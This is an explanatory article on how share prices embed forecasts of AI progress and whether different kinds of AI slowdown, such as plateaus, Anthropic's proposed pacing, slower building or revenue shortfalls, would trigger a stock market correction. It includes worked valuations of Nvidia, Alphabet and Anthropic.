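# Would a slowdown in AI cause a stock market correction? How markets price expected AI progress

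## How a share price contains a forecast, and what counts as a correction

A share is a part-ownership of a company, and its price depends mostly on profits that the company has not yet made. According to the July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, the share prices of many AI companies rest on forecasts of strong long-term earnings growth, and these forecasts are highly uncertain. The Bank also reports that companies that build and sell AI now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of roughly 500 large American companies, compared with about a quarter in 2022. If AI improved or spread more slowly than investors expect, the forecasts would presumably fall, and so would the companies' share prices. It is less clear that the whole stock market would fall too, or that the wider economy would suffer.

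### What a share is worth

In standard finance theory, a share is worth all the cash its owners will ever receive from it, with each payment marked down for the wait. Owners receive that cash through dividends and when the company buys back its own shares. Nvidia, whose chips run most of the AI industry, returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in these two ways in the three months to 25 October 2026. A company that pays out nothing today can still be valuable if investors expect it to pay later.

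The markdown for waiting depends on the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. At a discount rate of 9%, $109 due in twelve months is worth $100 now, because $100 invested at 9% would grow to $109. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the cash expected in each year and r for the discount rate, and the value of the share is:

Value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Nobody can forecast every future year separately, so a common shortcut assumes that the cash grows at a constant rate g forever. Each term is then the previous term multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r, the endless sum collapses to something much simpler:

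Value = C₁/(r − g)

A share that should pay $5 next year, with a discount rate of 9% and expected growth of 4% a year, is worth $5/(0.09 − 0.04), or $100. About $37 of that comes from the first ten years of payments and $63 from later ones. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, the value drops to $5/0.06, or about $83, a loss of 17%, even though next year's expected payment is still $5.

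A share's price is more sensitive to a cut in expected growth when that growth is higher. At 6% growth, the same $5 gives a price of $167, and cutting growth by one percentage point lowers the price to $125, a loss of 25%. A delay lowers the price less: if every payment on the original $100 share arrives one year late, its value falls to about $92. The size of the fall therefore depends a lot on whether investors expect a slowdown to delay profits or reduce them permanently.

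The constant-growth formula is too crude to use on its own for a company that is growing very fast. Nvidia's revenue rose 103% in a year, but using 103% as g gives a meaningless result, because no company can grow faster than the discount rate forever. Analysts usually forecast the fast years one by one and apply the formula only to the slower years that follow.

A share price contains a forecast in the sense that the formula also works backwards. If the share above trades at $100 and is expected to pay $5 next year, r must exceed g by five percentage points. That gap is consistent with a discount rate of 9% and growth of 4%, but also with 7% and 2%. Anyone who extracts a growth forecast from a share price therefore has to assume a discount rate, and people who assume different rates will get different forecasts from the same price.

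### Why prices fall

One cause of a fall in a share price is that investors expect less cash from the company. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, even though revenue at its cloud division had more than doubled. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, links the drop to earnings and revenue below analysts' forecasts. Google's search revenue, for example, grew 12%, while analysts had expected 15%. Alphabet's share price already reflected the growth investors expected, so a smaller increase could lower it even though revenue was still growing.

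The discount rate can also rise while the outlook for the company stays the same. Investors build the rate from the yield on safe government bonds plus an extra return for taking risk. In the example, a rise from 9% to 10% takes the $100 share to $83, the same loss as from one point less growth. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Traders that day saw a quarter-point rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as nearly certain at its meeting of 8–9 December. Because investors already expect that rise, it should have little effect on share prices when it comes, though a surprise in either direction could move them. So a fall in AI shares while bond yields are climbing is weak evidence about the outlook for AI.

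Investors reprice a share when they revise the cash they expect from it or the return they want for holding it, which is the discount rate. Forced selling happens when a fall in price obliges investors who bought shares with borrowed money to sell, even if they have changed neither their forecast nor the return they want. In July the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' balances with the banks that finance their share trading had grown by around 40% in a year, and that the funds' positions had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors.

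Leveraged exchange-traded funds use borrowing or similar contracts to multiply the daily return on a set of shares, which forces them to sell when prices fall and buy when prices rise. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return and holds $200 of shares against $100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall 10%, the fund holds $180 of shares and its investors have $80 left. To get back to a ratio of two, it must cut its holding to $160 by selling $20 of shares. American funds of this kind held only about $200 billion in July, against $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, so they can worsen a fall more easily than they can start one. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that weaknesses the Bank had identified earlier had since amplified some market moves.

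### Corrections, bear markets, crashes and bubbles

A correction is a fall of more than 10% in a share index from its recent peak. Morningstar's *What's the Difference Between a Bear Market and a Correction?* uses "correction" only for falls of less than 20%, because a fall of 20% or more is a bear market. The S&P 500 entered a correction on 20 November 2026, when it closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, *Fortune*, 2026).

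"Crash" has no agreed threshold. *What Is a Stock Market Correction?*, an explainer from the investment-advice company The Motley Fool, uses the word for larger falls that often bring panic and worse economic damage.

Corrections are common. Veiga (2026), in *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, an Associated Press article, gives figures from the research firm CFRA for the S&P 500 since 1946. The index fell more than 10% but recovered before reaching a bear market 25 times. On average, it lost 14.1% in these corrections, took 130 days to reach the bottom and needed another 112 to regain its losses. Another 14 declines, a little over a third of all falls past 10%, became bear markets, with an average loss of 32%. The proportion is similar in a shorter record that Lichtenberg quotes from Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade, in which five of the 15 corrections from record highs since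 1983 became bear markets. Even the long rise from March 2009 to February 2020 included five corrections, over worries that ranged from interest rates to European government debt.

A bubble is a period in which prices climb well above any reasonable estimate of future cash flows, often because buyers count on selling to someone else at a higher price. Calling something a bubble is therefore a claim that prices were too high before they fell, whereas a correction is defined only by how far they fell.

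This is why a correction does not prove there was a bubble. In the example above, the share lost 17% when expected growth fell from 4% to 3%, but the 4% forecast may have been sensible given the evidence investors had at the time. A rise in bond yields could have caused the same loss even if investors had made no error about the company. The absence of a correction does not prove that prices are sound either, since overpriced shares can keep rising for years.

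Analysts disagreed about the November fall. Veiga quotes David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs, who thought a bubble was popping and had much further to go, and the analyst Dan Ives, who saw panic. Karan Ramchandani of the investment firm Post Oak Group thought investors were re-evaluating the sector and becoming choosier. A 10% drop fits all three readings. Choosing between them requires an estimate of what the shares were worth before the fall that doesn't depend on their price. Tests for bubbles are meant to provide that estimate.

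### Which companies depend on AI, and how they earn money

Much of the AI industry is a chain in which one company's spending is another company's revenue. Chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the memory producers Micron and Samsung sell the hardware. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products, and smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. A chipmaker's sales depend on its customers' construction budgets. If those budgets merely stopped growing, its sales might stop growing too, even with every existing data centre fully in use. Nvidia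 also has supply commitments of $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, which would be a burden if orders fell sharply.

The customers with the biggest budgets are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and, by most counts, Meta. They rent out computing power and sell software, but they also have large older businesses in advertising, search or retail, so AI accounts for only part of their value. Their capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. This spending has used cash that shareholders might otherwise receive. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion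 in a year.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are younger companies that buy AI chips, often with debt, and rent them out. Their profit is the rent left after interest, running costs and depreciation on chips that age quickly. They have no other business, such as search or retail, to support them, so they depend on lenders as well as customers. When SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, had to offer 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale in November, the technology analyst Luke Lango took this as a sign that credit was becoming scarce for weaker AI borrowers and named CoreWeave and Nebius, as Lichtenberg reports.

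AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the models and charge for them through subscriptions and usage fees. Because their largest cost is computing power, much of their revenue goes to cloud providers and chipmakers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.414 trillion, which let ordinary investors own part of a model developer directly.

Suppliers of electricity, cooling, networking and chipmaking machinery are further removed from AI itself. They earn money when someone builds a data centre, and good news about a single site can raise their share prices sharply. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, rose more than 18% on 1 December on reports that SpaceX would use its products to power a data centre in Texas, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

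Software companies are hard to classify because AI could help or hurt them. Better AI may give Salesforce, which sells subscriptions to business software, new features to charge for, or it may let customers do the same work with fewer subscriptions or with software they build themselves. An AI slowdown would be good news for a software company that better AI would hurt. Alphabet's position is also somewhat mixed, since it sells AI through its cloud business while some investors fear that AI is taking business from its search engine.

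### The argument in five premises

The argument that an AI slowdown would cause a correction, and that the correction would harm the wider economy, depends on five premises. Each can be false while the others are true. The first four lead to the correction, and the fifth is needed only for the claim about economic harm.

1. Share prices assume that AI will keep progressing. The alternative is that they mostly assume wider use of models that already exist. The Bank of England names the building of infrastructure, access to finance and the pace of adoption as the things on which earnings forecasts depend, and all of these could continue for some time without much better models.

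2. A slowdown would cut expected profits. For a chipmaker this seems likely. It is less clear for a hyperscaler, which would lose some future revenue but could also stop spending so much, and for a software company that AI threatens to replace it may be false.

3. Investors have not already priced the slowdown in. This is a matter of degree. Suppose a share is worth $100 if progress continues and $50 if it slows. If investors put the chance of a slowdown at 30%, the share should trade near $85 (leaving aside any extra return for risk), and it would lose 41% when the slowdown came. If they put the chance at 90%, it should trade near $55 and would lose only 9%.

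4. AI companies are large enough to move the index. If they are half of the S&P 500, a 20% fall in their shares takes 10% off the index, provided that all other shares stand still. They may not. On 2 December Nvidia fell more than 3% while investors moved money into health care and other sectors, and the S&P 500 lost just 0.04%, as Xinhua reports.

5. Their fall would harm the economy. MoneyAM, a financial news site, reports that the Bank of England's hypothetical scenario of a fall in AI shares could cut the UK's gross domestic product by as much as 2.2 percentage points. Against that, the Bank of England found in November that repeated swings in expected AI earnings had so far spread little from one market to another, and that the UK financial system had been resilient. Those swings were a milder test than the scenario, so they leave open what a deeper and longer fall would do.

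## The different things an AI slowdown can mean

In the autumn of 2026, people used the word "slowdown" for a waiting rule at Anthropic, for local votes against data centres, and for doubts about how much customers would pay for AI. These have different causes and would hurt different companies, so the premise that a slowdown would cut expected profits may hold for only some kinds of slowdown.

### Four kinds of slowdown

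In a capability plateau, new models stop improving much for technical reasons, perhaps because larger training runs bring smaller gains. In a deliberate slowdown, companies choose, or governments require, a slower pace than is technically possible. In a building slowdown, companies build fewer data centres and buy fewer chips, however the models progress. A revenue shortfall means customers pay less for AI than investors expected, even if the models keep improving.

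One kind of slowdown can cause another, though each can also happen alone. If customers pay too little, lenders may stop financing data centres, and developers short of computing power may then train weaker models.

There were signs in late 2026 that data-centre building was slowing. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) report in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. They also cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. Financing also became harder to find. New debt issued for AI worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. However, debt sales vary a lot from month to month, and the hyperscalers' capital spending was still growing rapidly in the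 third quarter. Slower growth would not surprise everyone, since some investors were already preparing for it in July, according to Masoni (2026) in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

The evidence for a revenue shortfall is mostly a forecast. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the research firm Gartner, which expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. This comparison overstates the shortfall a little, because buildings and power connections will still earn money after 2030, but it also understates it, because running costs come out of revenue before any of it pays for construction. MacCarthy and Klaus add that companies are controlling their AI bills by moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and by sending each task to the cheapest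 model that can do it, so a developer can lose revenue even while total use of AI grows.

### Measured capability shows no plateau

In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published new measurements of AI models' time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The growth rate seems more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,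 but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no strong diminishing returns.

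Progress is weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

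Naam's comparison is better evidence for a possible revenue shortfall than for a plateau. Customers pay for help with their own messy work, so models could keep improving on METR's tasks while sales fall short of expectations. A plateau could still come, but it would break from the measured trend.

### The deliberate slowdown proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of frontier models, which are the most capable ones at any given time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

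In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal with three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

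*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November follow-up, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. It again rejects a stop or a pause. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

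These delays are short compared with the period a share price reflects. At METR's growth rate, a doubling takes about 110 days, so a 90-day wait would set progress back by less than one doubling even if all research stopped. Research would not stop, because staff could keep working with older models. Under the rule, developers could also still sell the new model to customers, so they could keep renting computing power. The effect on chip orders would probably be slight unless the broader pacing element reduced the amount of training.

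Some people doubt that even this much will happen. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, pointed out in September that no developer had announced a moratorium on training. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his view that either everyone races or everyone agrees to slow. Anthropic's later delay was a real step, but it involved one company and lasted weeks. The proposals can also be read as commercially motivated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that binds every company might protect the leader's position, whereas a company that slows alone gives its rivals time to overtake it.

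### Who gains and who loses

Chip orders are the most exposed part of the AI supply chain. A building slowdown reduces them directly. A plateau reduces orders for chips used in training, and a revenue shortfall reduces orders later, after customers and lenders see the disappointing figures and cut their budgets.

How a slowdown in data centre construction affects cloud companies depends largely on its cause. If local opposition or a shortage of electricity holds back construction while demand stays strong, computing power becomes scarce and the owners of finished data centres can charge more for it. But if construction slows because customers are unwilling to pay, finished data centres stand partly empty and rents fall.

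The two kinds of slowdown also affect AI developers differently. Scarce computing power raises their largest cost, although MacCarthy and Klaus think scarcity would benefit them by pushing them from training towards inference, which means running finished models for paying customers. A plateau affects them mainly through competition. Customers pay extra for a leading model because it is better, and cheaper rivals can catch up when it stops improving.

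A plateau or a deliberate slowdown in AI gives more time to the software companies that better AI would hurt. A shortfall in AI revenue helps them only if customers have lost interest in AI. If customers are paying less because AI has become cheaper, the threat to older software grows.

The table gives the likely first effects on profits, before any wider fall in markets or damage to the economy.

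| Kind of slowdown | Chipmakers | Hyperscalers | AI developers | Software companies that AI threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Lose training orders, keep some orders for inference | Mixed: lower spending now, slower cloud growth later | Leaders lose, followers gain | Gain |
| Deliberate slowdown | Lose little under the 2026 plan, more if training falls | Mixed | A company that slows alone loses; leaders may gain if all slow | Gain time |
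| Building slowdown | Lose most | Gain cash, and higher rents if demand holds | Lose through dearer computing, save on training | Gain a little |
| Revenue shortfall | Lose after a lag | Lose | Lose | Gain if interest in AI fades, lose if AI gets cheaper |

### Three hard cases

If models stopped improving but businesses kept adopting them, there would be a plateau without a revenue shortfall. MacCarthy and Klaus think this would do little harm to users, because existing models are good enough for almost all normal business purposes. They note that spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

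Chipmakers could still suffer badly, because chip orders depend on how fast the need for computing grows, and that growth can stop while AI use is still rising. For example, a developer might use half its computing power for training and half for inference. If it stopped training and paid use grew by 50% a year, inference would not fill the existing chips for about 20 months. Until then, the developer would need no additional chips, even though its business was growing fast. Real developers would continue some training and replace old chips, so the drop in orders would be smaller.

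In a second case, models become so efficient that the industry needs fewer chips, so building slows even though capability does not. If a new model does each task with half as many chips, total demand for inference chips falls only if customers less than double their use. They might well more than double it, since cheaper AI is worth using for more things. If demand does fall, chipmakers lose even though AI has improved, developers gain from lower costs, and hyperscalers can build less but may earn less on the chips they already own. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, mentions such a shift to efficient models as a reason to build more cautiously.

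The third case is a pause by American developers that Chinese developers do not join. Chinese models would catch up and perhaps take the lead, and companies that already use open-weight models could easily switch to Chinese ones. American developers would lose revenue, but American hyperscalers would lose less because they can run open-weight models in their own data centres and charge for the computing. Chipmakers would lose domestic orders for chips used in training, and export controls would stop them from making up the loss in China.

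Amodei wants to keep those controls, and argues that they and America's existing lead leave room for reasonable precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees, and supports the three bills Amodei backs to restrain Chinese AI development. However, protecting America's lead this way during a slowdown would also deny chipmakers a market that could replace lost sales.

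### Would the hyperscalers gain?

Luria argues that the hyperscalers can choose whether to keep building data centres. If AI keeps improving exponentially, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will build more to meet demand. If progress slows, he told Roytburg, they will "just digest what they have". Revenue from existing data centres could keep rising while capital spending fell, so free cash flow would jump. Luria compares this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it cut back its warehouse building, kept using the warehouses it had, and saw its cash flow surge. Nvidia and CoreWeave don't have this option because their businesses depend on data centre construction. Share prices on the morning of 14 September fitted this division, with chipmakers down and three of the four hyperscalers up.

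Cutting capital spending raises a company's free cash flow but doesn't necessarily make the company more valuable. Suppose a planned data centre would cost $10 billion, and its future income, after running costs and discounted to today, is worth $13 billion. Cancelling it adds $10 billion to free cash flow over the construction period but lowers the company's value by $3 billion. If the future income is worth only $8 billion, cancelling the project raises the company's value by $2 billion. Hyperscalers therefore gain from a slowdown only if it stops them from building projects whose future income is worth less than they cost.

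They might be doing that. Managers may have overestimated demand, or each company may be building mainly so that rivals don't take its customers. MacCarthy and Klaus describe competition in AI training as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts sensibly given what the other is doing and both end up worse off. The same reasoning can apply to data centres. If all the hyperscalers stopped building together, each could keep its customers and its money. The argument therefore depends on Luria's prediction that they would *all* stop.

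The comparison with warehouses is weaker because a warehouse is useful for decades, while AI chips age within years. A company that stops buying chips cannot collect returns on them for nearly as long as it could on warehouses.

The analyst Dan Ives rejected the idea that spending would fall. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, software companies, Meta and other model developers will use the time to catch up, and that China is not slowing at all. Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this view, chipmakers keep most of their orders and the hyperscalers don't get the extra cash. Luria also doubted that a real slowdown was under way, so he and Ives disagree less than they seem to. Ives's point applies best to a slowdown by one or two companies and much less to a plateau that stops everyone, because companies that caught up would then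 be stuck too.

Another objection is that hyperscalers need AI progress too. AI developers are among their largest cloud customers, and much of the recent growth in cloud revenue comes from demand for AI. Amazon and Alphabet also own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so they would lose money on those stakes if the developers fell in value. If developers stopped training, they would hand back rented computing power, and the hyperscalers would have less to "digest" than Luria supposes. His argument is strongest for a building slowdown in which customers still want all the existing capacity. It mostly fails in a revenue shortfall, because lower spending limits the losses without creating a gain.

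### Would slower spending prolong the boom?

Several investors go further and argue that slower spending would be good for the AI boom as a whole. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ed Yardeni, a veteran market strategist, considers three constraints on the boom healthy: the supply of finance, physical limits such as electricity, and political opposition. He argues that when capital is harder to get, companies have to choose their projects more carefully, which lowers the risk of building too much and of the collapse that usually follows. Croucher reports that Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, likewise said that a slowdown in spending "will extend the cycle over a longer time period".

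According to Ma, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics thinks a slower buildout would reduce demand for chips and other technology, which would keep inflation lower until about 2030 and make long-term interest rates less likely to climb. Lower rates would support share prices, including those of companies with no connection to AI.

The argument is weakest in its assumption that spending would slow gradually. Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance and keep spending, and Ma cites projections of nearly $800 billion this year for five large companies, including Oracle, and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Spending would then grow more slowly but stay very high. Nothing in the argument explains why a slowdown would stop there. Nvidia has committed to buying supplies for much larger sales, and neoclouds have debts to repay whether or not new customers arrive.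 If their troubles frightened lenders, stronger companies might have to cut back as well. Yardeni himself warns that share prices could fall further if the constraints get worse. Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, has warned that an outright halt to data-centre building risks a recession, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock's Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). Fink is describing a more extreme case than Yardeni's, and Oxford Economics thinks a nationwide pause is unlikely.

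A longer boom could also disappoint current shareholders, because later profits are worth less today and may go to different companies. Croucher recalls the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies built networks far ahead of demand. Demand eventually caught up, but by then many of the companies that built the networks had gone bankrupt.

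## How much future growth AI share prices assume

The growth implied by a share price can only be estimated as a range, because it depends on the discount rate and how long fast growth lasts. The calculation still shows roughly what has to happen for buyers at that price to earn the return they want, and how much they would lose if it didn't.

### Working backwards from a price

A simple valuation of a fast-growing company splits the future into two stages, a few fast years and then slow growth for ever. Write C for the cash earned for shareholders in the past year, g for the fast growth rate, N for the number of fast years and r for the discount rate. If x stands for (1 + g)/(1 + r), and growth drops to 4% after the fast years, then:

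Value = C × (x + x² + … + xᴺ) + C × xᴺ × 1.04/(r − 0.04)

The first part is the value of the years of fast growth, and the second is the value of all later years. Suppose a yearly cash flow of 100 grows 25% a year for eight years, and the discount rate is 10%. The cash flow reaches 596 in the eighth year. The fast-growth years are worth 1,484 today and the later years 4,820, for a total of about 6,300.

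An investor can also work backwards from a share price of 6,300 to the number of fast years buyers are paying for. If growth is 25% a year in the fast years and 4% a year afterwards, a discount rate of 10% implies eight fast years. At 9% the same price implies fewer than seven, and at 12% it implies between ten and eleven.

### What a plateau costs, and what a delay costs

If the fast growth lasts five years instead of eight, the company is worth about 4,030, or 36% less. The payments in the first five years are the same either way, so a buyer could see the company meet every forecast until then and still have overpaid. The loss comes from later payments, which are 42% smaller by the eighth year than they would have been and stay 42% smaller after that.

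A delay lowers the value much less than the early plateau does. If every payment arrives 90 days late, the value is divided by 1.10 to the power of 90/365, a loss of about 2.3%. The loss from most pauses would be slightly smaller, because the company would keep earning its present cash in the meantime. Every payment would have to arrive about four years and eight months late to lower the value as much as the early plateau. A rise in the discount rate from 10% to 11% lowers the value by 17%.

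A pause and a lasting plateau are therefore very different shocks, though both may be reported as slowdowns. If a company's shares fell 20% on news of a 90-day pause, investors must have seen the pause as a sign of a longer slowdown or expected it to do lasting harm.

A delay could do lasting harm in several ways, including through debt. Suppose a company's future cash is worth 100 and it owes 80, so its shares are worth 20. A delay that reduces the 100 by 2.3 lowers the value of the shares by nearly 12%. If the debt falls due during the delay and nobody will refinance it, shareholders may lose everything.

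Chips also lose value while idle. According to Zhang's article *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment earn back their cost in about three years and last five or six. A server that lasts five years has only two years to make a profit, so 90 idle days would eliminate about an eighth of that profit and an idle year would eliminate half. This matters only if the chips are idle, and they would mostly stay in use under the waiting period that Amodei proposes.

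Losing customers can be the most expensive consequence of a pause. A company that pauses alone and permanently loses 10% of its business to rivals is worth 10% less, on top of the 2.3%.

### Nvidia

At its peak Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion. Its latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, or $261 billion at an annual rate, so the peak value was about 22 times current annual profit. The two-stage formula can be applied by assuming that all profit eventually reaches shareholders, that fast growth lasts five years and that profit then grows 4% a year. Ten-year US government bonds yield about 5%, so a discount rate of 10% gives shareholders about five percentage points of extra annual return for taking risk.

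On these assumptions, profit had to grow only 9% a year for five years to justify the peak value. A discount rate of 9% lowers the required growth to 5% a year, and a rate of 12%, which may be more appropriate for such a volatile share, raises it to 17%.

That is surprisingly little for a company whose revenue has just doubled. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The increase is smaller when measured from the latest quarter's pace, and secwatch.observer reports that the company expects its gross margin to slip from about 75% to 71–72%. A cautious assumption is therefore that next year's profit will be 50% above the current rate, or $392 billion. At a 10% discount rate, the peak value then required profit of about $353 billion the year after, a fall of 10%,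 followed by growth of 4% a year.

Nvidia's peak price depended on chip sales staying far above their level of a year or two ago, but not on many more years of rapid growth. If profit grew only 4% a year from today's rate, the company would be worth about $4.5 trillion, 21% below the peak. If profit fell back to its rate in the same quarter of 2025, when Nvidia earned $31.9 billion, and then grew 4% a year, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion, 61% below the peak.

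Nvidia's outlook for the current quarter suggests that growth may be slowing. The company expects revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the last quarter, but this quarter has an extra week, so sales per week would rise only about 4%. Total revenue grew 20% in the previous quarter. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because companies often set outlooks they expect to beat.

### Alphabet

Hyperscalers need a different calculation because they currently have little free cash flow from which to project growth. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found free cash flow turned negative this year at most American hyperscalers. Their shareholders are paying for cash that will arrive only after construction slows or customers start paying much more.

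After its fall on 29 October, Alphabet was worth roughly $3.4 trillion. Suppose it has no free cash flow for three years, then free cash flow that grows 4% a year. To justify that value at a discount rate of 10%, free cash flow in the fourth year would have to be about $270 billion. The required amount is about $220 billion at a 9% discount rate and $380 billion at 12%.

Forecasts for the hyperscalers as a group suggest how demanding this is. Morgan Stanley expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to generate $1.23 trillion of operating cash flow between them in 2028, up from $739 billion in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. That averages about $308 billion each. Alphabet may well do better than the average, but $270 billion of free cash flow would leave an average company only $38 billion for capital spending. Meanwhile the bank expects the four to spend $1.64 trillion on data centres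 in 2028, more than all the cash their operations bring in. (Partners would presumably pay for part of this, since the forecast includes only $90 billion of new borrowing that year.)

So unless Alphabet's cash flow keeps growing strongly after 2028, its share price implies that the company will slow its building. This partly supports Luria's argument that hyperscalers can gain from a slowdown. Moody's economist Mark Zandi sees the same tension as a danger to investors. He warns that revenues cannot keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholder returns (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*).

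Nvidia's shareholders need hyperscalers to keep buying chips, while Alphabet's shareholders need the company to generate free cash flow. Both can happen if AI's end customers pay enough to cover continued chip purchases with money left over. If they pay less, at least one of the two share prices is too high.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its November IPO, above the initial range of $70–78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (the $1.414 trillion mentioned earlier presumably counts fewer shares). Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion, and seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On the second morning of trading, the shares were at around $90.80, about 9% above the offer price.

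Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the offer price was about 22 times yearly revenue, compared with about 12 times for Nvidia at its peak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

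Anthropic's reported profits are a poor basis for valuing the company. It lost $104 billion in nine months, but most of this was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, the operating margin was 15%. It had fallen from 19%, largely because Anthropic was renting extra computing power at high short-term prices.

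A valuation therefore has to start from revenue. This one assumes that Anthropic reinvests everything for five years, after which a quarter of its revenue becomes cash for shareholders, growing 4% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, Anthropic would have to grow 52% a year from today's rate to justify the offer value. Its yearly revenue would then be about $560 billion at the end of the five years, more than Nvidia's current $463 billion or so. If only 15% of revenue became cash, Anthropic would need $930 billion and growth of 69% a year. If the share stayed at a quarter but revenue grew 10% a year for another five years before slowing to 4%, Anthropic would need growth of only 45% a year in the first five.

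| Discount rate | Nvidia at its peak: profit growth a year for five years | Alphabet after 29 October: free cash flow in the fourth year | Anthropic at its offer price: revenue growth a year for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | $220 billion | 46% |
| 10% | 9% | $270 billion | 52% |
| 12% | 17% | $380 billion | 64% |

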